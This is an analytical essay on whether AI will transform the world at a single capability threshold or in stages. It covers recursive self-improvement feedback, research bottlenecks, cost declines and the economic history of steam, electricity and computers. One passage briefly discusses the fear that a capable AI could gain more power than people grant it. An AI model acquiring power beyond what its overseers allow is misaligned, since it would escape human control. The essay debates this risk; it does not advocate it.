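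Weak links, the tasks AI can't yet do, are a reason to expect less upheaval early on and more once AI can do every task. An AI that did 50% of a job instantly and for free would only double output, and one that did 90% would raise it only tenfold. The largest effects may come from moving from most tasks to all of them, which makes the word "all" in definitions of AGI more important than it looks.

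The formula assumes that people can move to whatever work remains. This is fairly plausible in AI research. Eth and Davidson point out that once AI does 95% of the tasks, human researchers can put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%, which is the same calculation. It is less plausible for a translator with no legal training whose remaining work is in a courtroom. The formula also assumes that the remaining work is always necessary, but customers sometimes switch to a product that needs less of it.

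The last tasks to be automated also differ between industries, so each industry might have its late surge at a different time. This argument leads to a single threshold only if the last weak links disappear at about the same time everywhere, or if one industry, such as AI research, matters more than the rest.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% deserves some caution.

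These two findings seem compatible under the weak-link formula. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The share would have to reach 50% for the pace to double. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true speed-up could be greater. Even so, a company in this position shouldn't expect a runaway yet. However, another six months of growth like the last six would bring the share to about half.

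*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other measurements, most of which are rising. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

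Lines of code don't measure discoveries, though, and OpenAI's figure measures how much AI it uses, not how much it benefits. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people on optimisation problems that the people have 8 to 40 hours to solve, but usually fail at complex debugging. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

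None of these figures measures the feedback itself, so Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate it. In their main calculation, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much effective research effort grows as AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets with better algorithms. The first is close to *r* in Eth and Davidson's model, which in effect sets the product of the other two at 1 because, in that model, AI does all the research and doubling the software doubles the workforce.

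Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the first quantity is about 1. An extra point on the index would then have to make AI research about 15% more productive to generate just enough extra research to yield another point.

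Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of Mythos Preview reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be lower than 9%. But the 9% is an average over a period when the gain per point was probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

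Based on the choice of inputs alone, I would call the conclusion plausible but fragile, because a different estimate of algorithmic progress can reverse it.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of building a model. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the requirement falls to about 7% per point, below the 9%. Another estimate, for the initial training of the largest models, is 2.5 times a year, which raises the requirement to about 18%.

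The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable AI brings in money to buy chips, and more chips make AI more capable. This loop would make acceleration easier to sustain, although Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

Forecasts of automated research have become more common among the people building these systems. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the subject. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. In May, Clark had estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

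Forecasters were more cautious when METR asked them a different question in August 2025. It asked how likely it was that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. Both they and Clark could be right, because Clark's forecast is about automation rather than acceleration. An AI could build its successor without help even if each generation were harder to improve than the last.

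### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI already automated a significant part of AI research in 2025, according to *AGI is not a milestone*, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that progress will run away because bottlenecks remain. Some abilities may require data from people or from contact with the real world, which takes time to collect. Computing power costs money. Researchers also concentrate on popular ideas and neglect the ones that would lead to breakthroughs.

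Computing power is the best documented of these bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. So a million new researchers might not achieve much without chips to test their ideas on.

Eth and Davidson reasonably reply that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can also be informative about large models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that as the best models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too. Evidence also suggests that some algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, in which case researchers would need more chips to benefit from better ideas.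 One attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

Training time is another constraint on an intelligence explosion, since the largest runs take months. But if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Slow training would therefore delay an explosion without preventing it, as long as developers can keep shortening the runs while the models keep improving.

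Nobody has good evidence on whether AI systems doing research would crowd into the same ideas. They might explore neglected ideas because each hour of their work would cost little, or millions of copies of one model might all pursue the same idea.

AI research can have weak links too. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, training still needs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve holds it back. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than in the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

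These objections are strong reasons to expect weaker feedback than the simplest model implies. They don't show that the feedback must stay below 1, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that they do.

### A threshold in the feedback

If one threshold matters more than the others, the best candidate is the point at which a small gain in AI capability starts to lead to larger gains in later generations of AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number is the amount by which a gain in capability raises later research productivity, multiplied by the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The threshold is 1, below which the effects of a gain die away.

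This point need not coincide with human-level ability. AI could match people at every research task and still have an *r* of 0.8, in which case each doubling would take longer than the last. *r* could also pass 1 while AI still needs people. Suppose each extra point on Epoch's index lets AI take over one more percentage point of research work, and the weak-link formula holds. Going from 50% to 51% then makes research only 2% faster, but going from 93% to 94% makes it 17% faster, which is more than the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require. The one-for-one rate is invented, but with numbers like these, AI would cross the threshold while people still do about 7% of the research, and possibly while it is still very bad at driving or nursing.

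Fast progress doesn't prove that the feedback's reproduction number has passed 1. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips or staff speed up research without changing that number. A single company's figures may not settle the matter either, because improvements spread between companies. The industry as a whole could be above 1 even if every company is below 1 on its own.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago nuclear pile only partly fits this threshold. Unlike a nearly critical pile, AI research just below the threshold could still advance very fast, as the thousandfold gain in 25 months at *r* = 0.8 shows. Just above the threshold, the acceleration would be hard to notice at first.

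How dramatic the change becomes depends on how far the reproduction number rises above 1 and how long each generation of AI takes to build. If the number is 1.2 and a generation takes six months, an extra gain in capability can grow by at most about 20% every six months, however many researchers are working. The finite-time explosion in the simpler model happens only if improvements feed back immediately or with ever shorter delays. The number can also fall below 1 again as the remaining improvements get harder to find, so even a self-sustaining acceleration may be temporary.

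## Why might change come as a series of transformations?

Even if AI research crosses the feedback threshold, faster research would not immediately transform the world. The two versions of the staged view give different reasons for expecting several steps. In the slow version, people and institutions take a long time to absorb each new ability. In the fast version, AI keeps improving after it reaches human level and causes one upheaval after another, each before anyone has recovered from the last.

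### Four stages, most of them at human speed

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents the slow version of this view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and call both transformative, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

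*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from the laboratory to daily life into four stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides with the same title. First, researchers find new methods that give AI new capabilities, as with large language models. Companies then build products on those methods, such as an editor in which AI helps write code. Early adopters find uses for the products, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt by changing what they do and how they do it, for which Narayanan's example is extreme personalisation.

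Each stage depends on something different. New methods need ideas, data and computing power. A product needs someone who knows a trade well enough to see why a clever model isn't yet useful in it. According to *AGI is not a milestone*, one key innovation in AI code editors was an interface that lets programmers check the AI's text at different levels of abstraction. Nursing and tax law have different obstacles and need different solutions. Adoption and adaptation need trained staff, new ways of organising work, and laws and norms that let companies use AI.

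Even if AI could speed up the first stage without limit, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the other three to run at human speed. Suppose one use of AI needs two years of research, three of product development, five of early adoption and 15 of reorganisation, one after the other. If AI made the research instantaneous, the whole process would take 23 years instead of 25.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on whether a particular model disappoints or impresses. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, probably in part because the model had let people down. They found this strange, and wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers whom GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might not have understood it.

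The weak point is the assumption that AI can't do much to shorten the later stages. This looks most doubtful for product development, because a lot of it is programming, and the code editor in Narayanan's example makes programming faster. Developers still have to spend time with nurses to find out what they need. Reorganisation would also go faster if an AI agent could take over a departing employee's job using the same inbox and forms, because nobody would have to redesign anything. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". They pointed out in May 2025 that no company had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial. That was a fair point, but the lack of a product is weaker evidence than the slowness of institutions, since a company may release the product the following year.

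In this version, the separate transformations come from differences between fields. Mistakes do much more harm in some jobs than in others, so even a system that is equally capable in every field becomes useful in them at different times. Narayanan and Kapoor expect sectors to get products that can automate most of their tasks at "vastly different times". They also expect AI to change the world through "millions of boring little business process adaptations". A historian could reasonably describe these as one slow transformation or as many, but no single level of AI ability is decisive in either case.

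They apply similar reasoning to the danger that people lose control of AI. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power is what its surroundings allow it to change. Since people design those surroundings, AI could pass any threshold of capability without gaining power. This argument works as long as AI has only the power that people give it, but Yudkowsky fears that a capable enough system would get more.

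### A billion-dollar job for a thousand dollars

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which the transformations come quickly in *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after AGI. By AGI, they mean a system about as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks. They suggest in the abstract that "a series of transformative societal changes" may describe the future better than a single step caused by AGI.

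The suggestion that change might come as a series of transformations is cautious. It rests on the possibility that AI progress will keep accelerating, which the report says nobody can rule out. The body of the report is about technology and mostly leaves the effects on society to others, so it never argues for the series in detail, but it does describe several mechanisms that might produce one.

In one of these mechanisms, which Genewein and colleagues call Cognitive Industrialization, companies standardise automated mental work and build the infrastructure to do it on a very large scale. This could happen even if the best models stopped improving, because AI at today's level would keep getting cheaper.

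Genewein and colleagues start from effective compute, which they estimate is growing about tenfold a year. That figure is the product of three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get the same result with about a third of the computation. The product is 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Higher spending doesn't make a given job cheaper, so only the trends in hardware and algorithms lower its price. Together, those two cut the price by a factor of about 4.5 a year, close to the fourfold annual fall that Genewein and colleagues use for a fixed workload. At a fourfold fall each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

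A steady fall in price can open up new uses in stages. If the price falls fourfold each year, a customer who would pay *V* for a job that costs *C* today has to wait log(*C*/*V*)/log 4 years. A drug company that would pay $1 million for an analysis that costs $1 billion today waits about five years, while a town council that would pay $1,000 for a planning study that costs $16,000 today waits two. This would be a real series even though the AI crosses no capability threshold on either date, and it could unfold much faster than electricity spread.

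But the figures cover only computing. If the billion-dollar project includes $50 million of laboratory work, it will still cost at least $50 million however cheap computing becomes. Lower prices also don't make an unreliable system reliable, though they let people run many copies and compare their answers. And prices would have to keep falling fourfold for a decade, and Genewein and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how long current growth rates can last.

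### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues also describe four routes by which AI could advance from AGI to superintelligence. By their standard, a superintelligent system should at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

The most familiar route to more capable AI is to keep increasing model size, data and computing power. Another is a change of paradigm, such as a new architecture or training method, which is almost impossible to forecast.

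AI systems could also become superintelligent as a group, much as a research institute can solve problems none of its members could solve alone. Suppose companies can afford to run only 1,000 copies of the first AGI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, after five years they could run 100 million copies, or a million copies at a hundred times the speed, even if no copy is smarter than the first. Nobody yet knows which problems such groups would be good at, or how much of the gain they would lose to the work of coordinating.

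The last route is recursive improvement. In the usual version, AI writes better code and designs better chips for its successors. Genewein and colleagues add two other versions. In one, which they compare with human culture, AI systems leave behind proofs, tools and data that save later systems from repeating the work. In the other, which they compare with the division of labour, AI systems specialise, which makes them more efficient and frees up resources for more specialisation.

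All four routes could operate at once, and each could speed up the others. Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that might slow them down, along with what might counter each one.

| Friction | The problem | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models outgrow the supply of good training data | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep multiplying | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
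| Current methods | Large pretrained networks may not be enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Researchers find the easy ideas first | Large numbers of cheap AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data | Learning by interacting with the world, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to grade general ability far above human level | Tests that AI builds and human judges whom AI assists |
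| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or a backlash lead people to restrain AI | Commercial pressure and rivalry between countries |

Genewein and colleagues suspect that the increasing difficulty of research will slow progress only slightly. They cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, companies could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. They acknowledge that this is slightly too generous, because part of the tenfold growth comes from extra spending. With costs falling fourfold a year, it would take about two years, still far less than the half century over which chip research became that much harder. But AI researchers would also need experiments, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

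They illustrate the abstraction barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text that contains only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity. This thought experiment proves nothing about real models. But if the barrier exists, AI would have to discover new concepts by testing them against the physical world, and its progress might slow to the speed of experiments.

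The strength of these frictions affects whether there is a series at all. If they are weak, AI could go from human level to superintelligence without stopping. If they stop progress until somebody finds a way around them, each solution could begin a new stage. If they are too strong to overcome, there are no further stages. Genewein and colleagues guess, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or progress fairly smoothly to a weak form of superintelligence. A smooth rise isn't itself a series, so any separate transformations would have to come from what people do with the AI.

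### Intelligence, technology, industry

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes three explosions. In the first, AI rapidly improves AI. In the second, a technology explosion, many AIs doing research speed up science and engineering in general. This leads to the third, an industrial explosion, in which industry expands very fast.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for a technology explosion depends on a difference in growth rates. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. This makes little difference while AI's share of research is tiny. According to Genewein and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year. Suppose AI starts with 0.1% as much research effort as humans and grows at that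 rate, while human effort stays the same. Total effort rises by about 2% in the first year, 59% in the second, and tenfold in the third. Not all of that effort would lead to discoveries, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think it likely that advanced AI would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the century after 1925 running at ten times its actual speed. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Because human beings don't speed up, they also compare this to technology developing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

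Some fields would advance much faster than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology need little besides thought and computing power, while particle physics and drug development need slow or expensive experiments. So even a single surge in AI research would change the world in a series of stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the second explosion because they don't think producing new findings is the bottleneck in science. If they're right, AI would produce a huge number of findings for the same number of people to test, finance and use.

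Yet the two pairs agree that institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine was held almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this kind of delay that institutions will slow technology down, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that technology will outpace institutions.

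Which conclusion is right may depend on the technology. A vaccine can't reach patients until a regulator approves it, but people who discover a new way to break into computers can use it without anyone's approval. The case for slow change is most convincing for inventions that need permission or cooperation, and the case for fast change is most convincing for those that don't, which include many of the most dangerous ones.

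### When the weak links fall in different years

Under the weak-link formula, most of the gain comes as AI takes over the last of the work, so AI could transform industries one at a time even if it improved steadily in all of them. Suppose AI already does 60% of the work in software, 30% in accounting and none in hospital care, and takes over another ten percentage points of the work in each industry every year. The table shows output per hour of human work, compared with having no AI.

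| Industry | Now | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.5 | 10 | Labour no longer limits output | Labour no longer limits output |
| Accounting | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 | Labour no longer limits output |
| Hospital care | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, and hospitals probably won't automate on a schedule like this. But the example shows that industries can progress at the same rate and still be transformed years apart. A programmer would say AI changed everything in about year three, and a nurse would say year nine.

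Narayanan and Kapoor expect the weakest sector to hold back long-term growth. If that is strictly true, the staggered changes in individual industries add up to a single late change in the whole economy. Suppose people need software, accounting and hospital care in fixed proportions. Total output then can't grow faster than hospital care does, so it follows the bottom row of the table and surges around year nine. Real economies are more flexible, because accountants can retrain for hospital jobs and customers can buy more of whatever has become cheap. The more flexible the economy, the more clearly the earlier surges would show up in total output. So differences between industries are a good reason to expect staggered change for workers and firms, but a weaker reason to expect it in national growth figures.

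Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, describes general intelligence as a comprehensive collection of AI services instead of one general agent. One service might translate documents, another design circuits, and a third assign work to the other two. Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler for the idea that capable groups of AI systems could emerge from a market in such services, without anyone designing the whole.

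If each service becomes good enough at a different time, there may be no date on which AGI arrives, even if the services eventually cover everything people can do. But AI research could be one of those services, and Burtsev's reproduction number is calculated the same way whether a gain in capability comes from one agent or a thousand separate programs. So in Drexler's picture AGI is not the threshold, but there could still be one in the feedback from automated AI research to AI capability.

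### Does AGI still start the series?

If a series of transformations begins only because AGI has arrived, AGI may still be the decisive step. One way to check is to ask how much of the series would still happen if AI stopped improving just short of AGI.

Nearly all of the slow version would still happen. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on spreading AI, including existing AI, which they expect to take decades. Cognitive Industrialization would also still hold, provided that the price of running existing models keeps falling. Most of Drexler's services would still appear, except those that AI never became good enough to provide.

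The three explosions mostly wouldn't happen without AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, because the first depends on such AI and the other two follow from the first. Weaker AI might speed up science, but it probably wouldn't produce a century of progress in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse explicitly argue against an "all or nothing" view of AI, in which the whole future depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals that people intend. They think humanity would also face a rapid succession of other hard decisions, for example about new weapons, concentrated power and the rights of digital beings. Someone can believe all of this and still believe that one level of AI capability sets it off. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the consequences to come in stages, but their account of the cause is close to the single-threshold view.

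However, a step can be necessary for everything that follows without being decisive. Nobody could have built factories without farmers to feed the workers, but the invention of farming didn't determine when factories would appear. AGI is decisive only if the later changes follow from it more or less by default. MacAskill and Moorhouse think those changes probably would follow once AI can replace human researchers. Genewein and colleagues leave this open. If AI levels off at human level until people find a new paradigm, superintelligence has its own threshold and AGI is one step among several, but AGI is the decisive step if AGI systems find the new paradigm themselves within months.

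The single-threshold view conflicts most clearly with the slow version. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that self-improving AI could cause some discontinuities, but they would still expect it to spread slowly. Cognitive Industrialization conflicts with the single-threshold view as long as cheaper AI matters more than better AI, which is much easier to believe if the best models stop improving than if they continue to improve. Cheap AI labour could also do AI research and help push the feedback past 1.

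Both views could therefore be partly right, at different times. AI might transform software, then accounting, then several sciences over ten or fifteen years, with no single change dominating, and then cross a threshold with far greater effects than all of these combined. People living through the earlier transformations would have good reason to believe that change comes in stages, and they might see no sign that this pattern was about to end.

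## How did steam, electricity and computers change economies in stages?

The slow version of the staged view relies heavily on history. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and much of the gain came as people found new ways to work with them. Economists have measured these changes in some detail and built theories on them, ranging from a fairly modest account of why the gains come late to the much bolder claim that economies move in waves lasting about half a century.

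### How inventors and users depend on each other

In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992, published in a journal in 1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe general-purpose technologies as openings for further invention rather than finished solutions. A bank can't do much with a chip until somebody writes banking software. Industries that use the technology therefore have to invent things too, and their inventions become more valuable as the core technology improves.

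New software in turn increases chip sales, and the extra sales pay for the development of better chips. This is a feedback loop like the one in AI research, but it depends on how quickly thousands of firms in other industries can change.

It can also stall. Suppose a chipmaker could develop a better chip for $100 million. Ten industries could each earn $30 million from it if they spent $10 million redesigning their products and paid the chipmaker $12 million. If all ten take part, the chipmaker makes $20 million and each industry makes $8 million. If only eight do, the chipmaker would collect $96 million, which is less than the chip costs to develop, so it doesn't develop it, even though doing so would have left the chipmaker and those eight industries $60 million better off in total. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that markets tend to develop and apply these technologies too little and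 too late.

Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* turned this idea into a model of economic growth. A new technology draws investment into the complementary inputs it needs, but it affects the economy only once enough of them exist. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first, then grow faster. The cycle starts again when the next technology arrives.

Economists disagree about how many technologies count as general purpose technologies. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, discuss one list that includes the waterwheel, the railway, the laser, the internet and even the factory system. They worry that history may not be long enough to contain so many separate revolutions. The label predicts very little if it fits nearly everything, so studying particular cases is more useful.

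### From one motor to hundreds

The economist Paul David made electrification the standard case. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) tried to explain why productivity growth had been disappointing while computers were spreading, and he found a parallel in the slow start of the dynamo, or electric generator. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats his figures for the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, when only 3% of homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

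Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories ran before electric motors. In a typical factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

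At first, manufacturers just replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms this way. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on much as before.

During the 1890s, some firms began to use "group drive", which gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops. One department could now work overtime while the others were shut, and firms could put machines for related jobs in the same workshop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so total costs fell by less than 1%.

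The bigger gains came from putting a motor on every machine ("unit drive"). This often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's maximum load. But with no shafts overhead, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes anywhere and build lighter, single-storey plants. In 1901, Francis Crocker told fellow engineers that factories often got 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so he may have overstated the gains. Still, the head of one locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

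Electric motors supplied 25% of factory power by 1909, just over 50% by 1919 and nearly 80% by 1929. David and Wright use total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Motors therefore already supplied half of factory power before the surge began. Group drive was still popular, so many of those motors were turning shafts that each ran several machines.

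Much of the delay made financial sense. A working steam-powered factory was often cheaper to keep than to replace. Electricity became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, as large regional power stations took over from generators inside factories. Conditions for investment improved in the 1920s, and firms built new plants designed for unit drive.

David and Wright think the productivity surge came from electrification and changes in the labor market together. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) uses David and Wright's comparison of industries to estimate that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3% annual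 productivity growth in manufacturing in the 1920s. Growth had been 0.5% a year over the previous two decades, so unit drive would explain half of the acceleration. The estimate rests on a correlation, however, and the industries that adopted unit drive fastest may also have been better managed.

Britain had a similar but smaller surge. Its manufacturing productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. British factories started late but electrified faster than American ones had, and by the end of the 1930s they had roughly caught up. David and Wright suggest that American firms gained more from electrification partly because they could hire high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and little had replaced them.

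### Why early growth is hard to see

Crafts compares the effects of steam, electricity and computers on national growth by means of growth accounting. This method splits the growth of output into the part that comes from extra capital, the part that comes from extra labour and a remainder, which is the growth of total factor productivity:

growth in productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

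For each technology, Crafts adds up the contribution of the new equipment, the productivity gains in making or running it and, where he can estimate them, the gains among its users. British railway capital, for instance, grew by 17.5% a year between 1830 and 1860 but earned only 0.9% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.16 percentage points a year.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth, in percentage points | Share of growth in output per person |
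|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.008 | 4% |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.012 | 2% |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 | 30% |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 | 55% |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

The figures for steam are surprisingly low. James Watt invented his improved engine in 1769, but water power remained cheaper for most users for a long time. Crafts cites an estimate that without Watt's engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Most of steam's contribution after 1830 came from railways. The table leaves out any productivity gains that steam brought to the industries using it, but Crafts's upper estimate for these is about 0.2 percentage points a year.

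Crafts's later article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), dates steam's peak effect on growth to about a hundred years after Watt's invention, because the technology realised its potential only when high-pressure engines arrived after 1850. The steam engine therefore added almost nothing to measured growth for most of the industrial revolution.

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, spreadsheets and databases were appearing in every workplace by 1987 but seemed to have no effect. That year, the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos.

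Crafts thinks economists had expected too much too soon. America's stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year from 1974 to 1990, but it earned only about 1% of national income, so it added 0.29 percentage points to annual growth. In the late 1990s the stock grew faster and earned nearly twice that share of income, so it added 0.65 points. Productivity growth also picked up outside the computer-making industries. Crafts suspects that firms were finally reorganising around computers, but he couldn't separate this effect from that of an economic boom.

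The comparison between technologies is less reliable than the table suggests. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which makes the growth in computing equipment look larger. Nobody has comparable prices for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that without this adjustment, computing before 1995 would still have contributed far more than steam, but only about as much as electricity.

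Forecasts based on these cases can fail. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity with information technology and took the continuing fall in computer prices as a reason for optimism about growth in the new century. But American productivity growth slowed at about that time and stayed weak through the 2010s, whereas the surge of the 1920s had begun an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s. David and Wright had advised against this kind of prediction in 1999, arguing that the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a lasting surge had to follow.

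### The productivity J-curve

Some of the early disappointment may come from the way statisticians measure productivity. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a paper quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that general-purpose technologies need "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments", such as retraining staff and redesigning jobs, before they bring benefits. A firm that buys a machine records an asset, but if it takes people off their usual work to reorganise the business, the figures mostly show lower output.

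Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. Over three years, some of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around a new technology. Each year one worker spends reorganising adds a quarter of a unit to output in every later year. The last column of the table also counts that year of work as an investment worth one unit.

| Year | People reorganising | Goods produced | Goods plus investment in reorganising |
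|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 82.5 | 102.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 97.5 | 107.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 110 | 110 |

Statisticians who count only goods would see productivity fall by 17.5% in two years and then rise by a third in the next two. On a graph, this looks roughly like a J. The last column never falls and never grows by more than 5% in a year.

Measured productivity is also too high at the end. The firm put 40 units of work into reorganising, and the extra ten units of goods a year are a 25% return on that investment. But the statisticians never recorded the investment, so they attribute the extra output to higher productivity.

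Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the hidden investment in the American economy partly from share prices, since investors should pay more for a company that owns valuable intangible assets. When they included the investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. This estimate is quite uncertain, because share prices can also be high when a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic.

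The J-curve can easily become an excuse for a technology that doesn't work. A useless technology also costs money and disrupts people's jobs, so its first two years could look exactly like those in the table. Better evidence that a technology works would be that firms which reorganise around it pull ahead of firms which only buy the equipment. Crafts cites studies of individual firms that found important delayed gains of this kind from computers.

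### Waves of half a century

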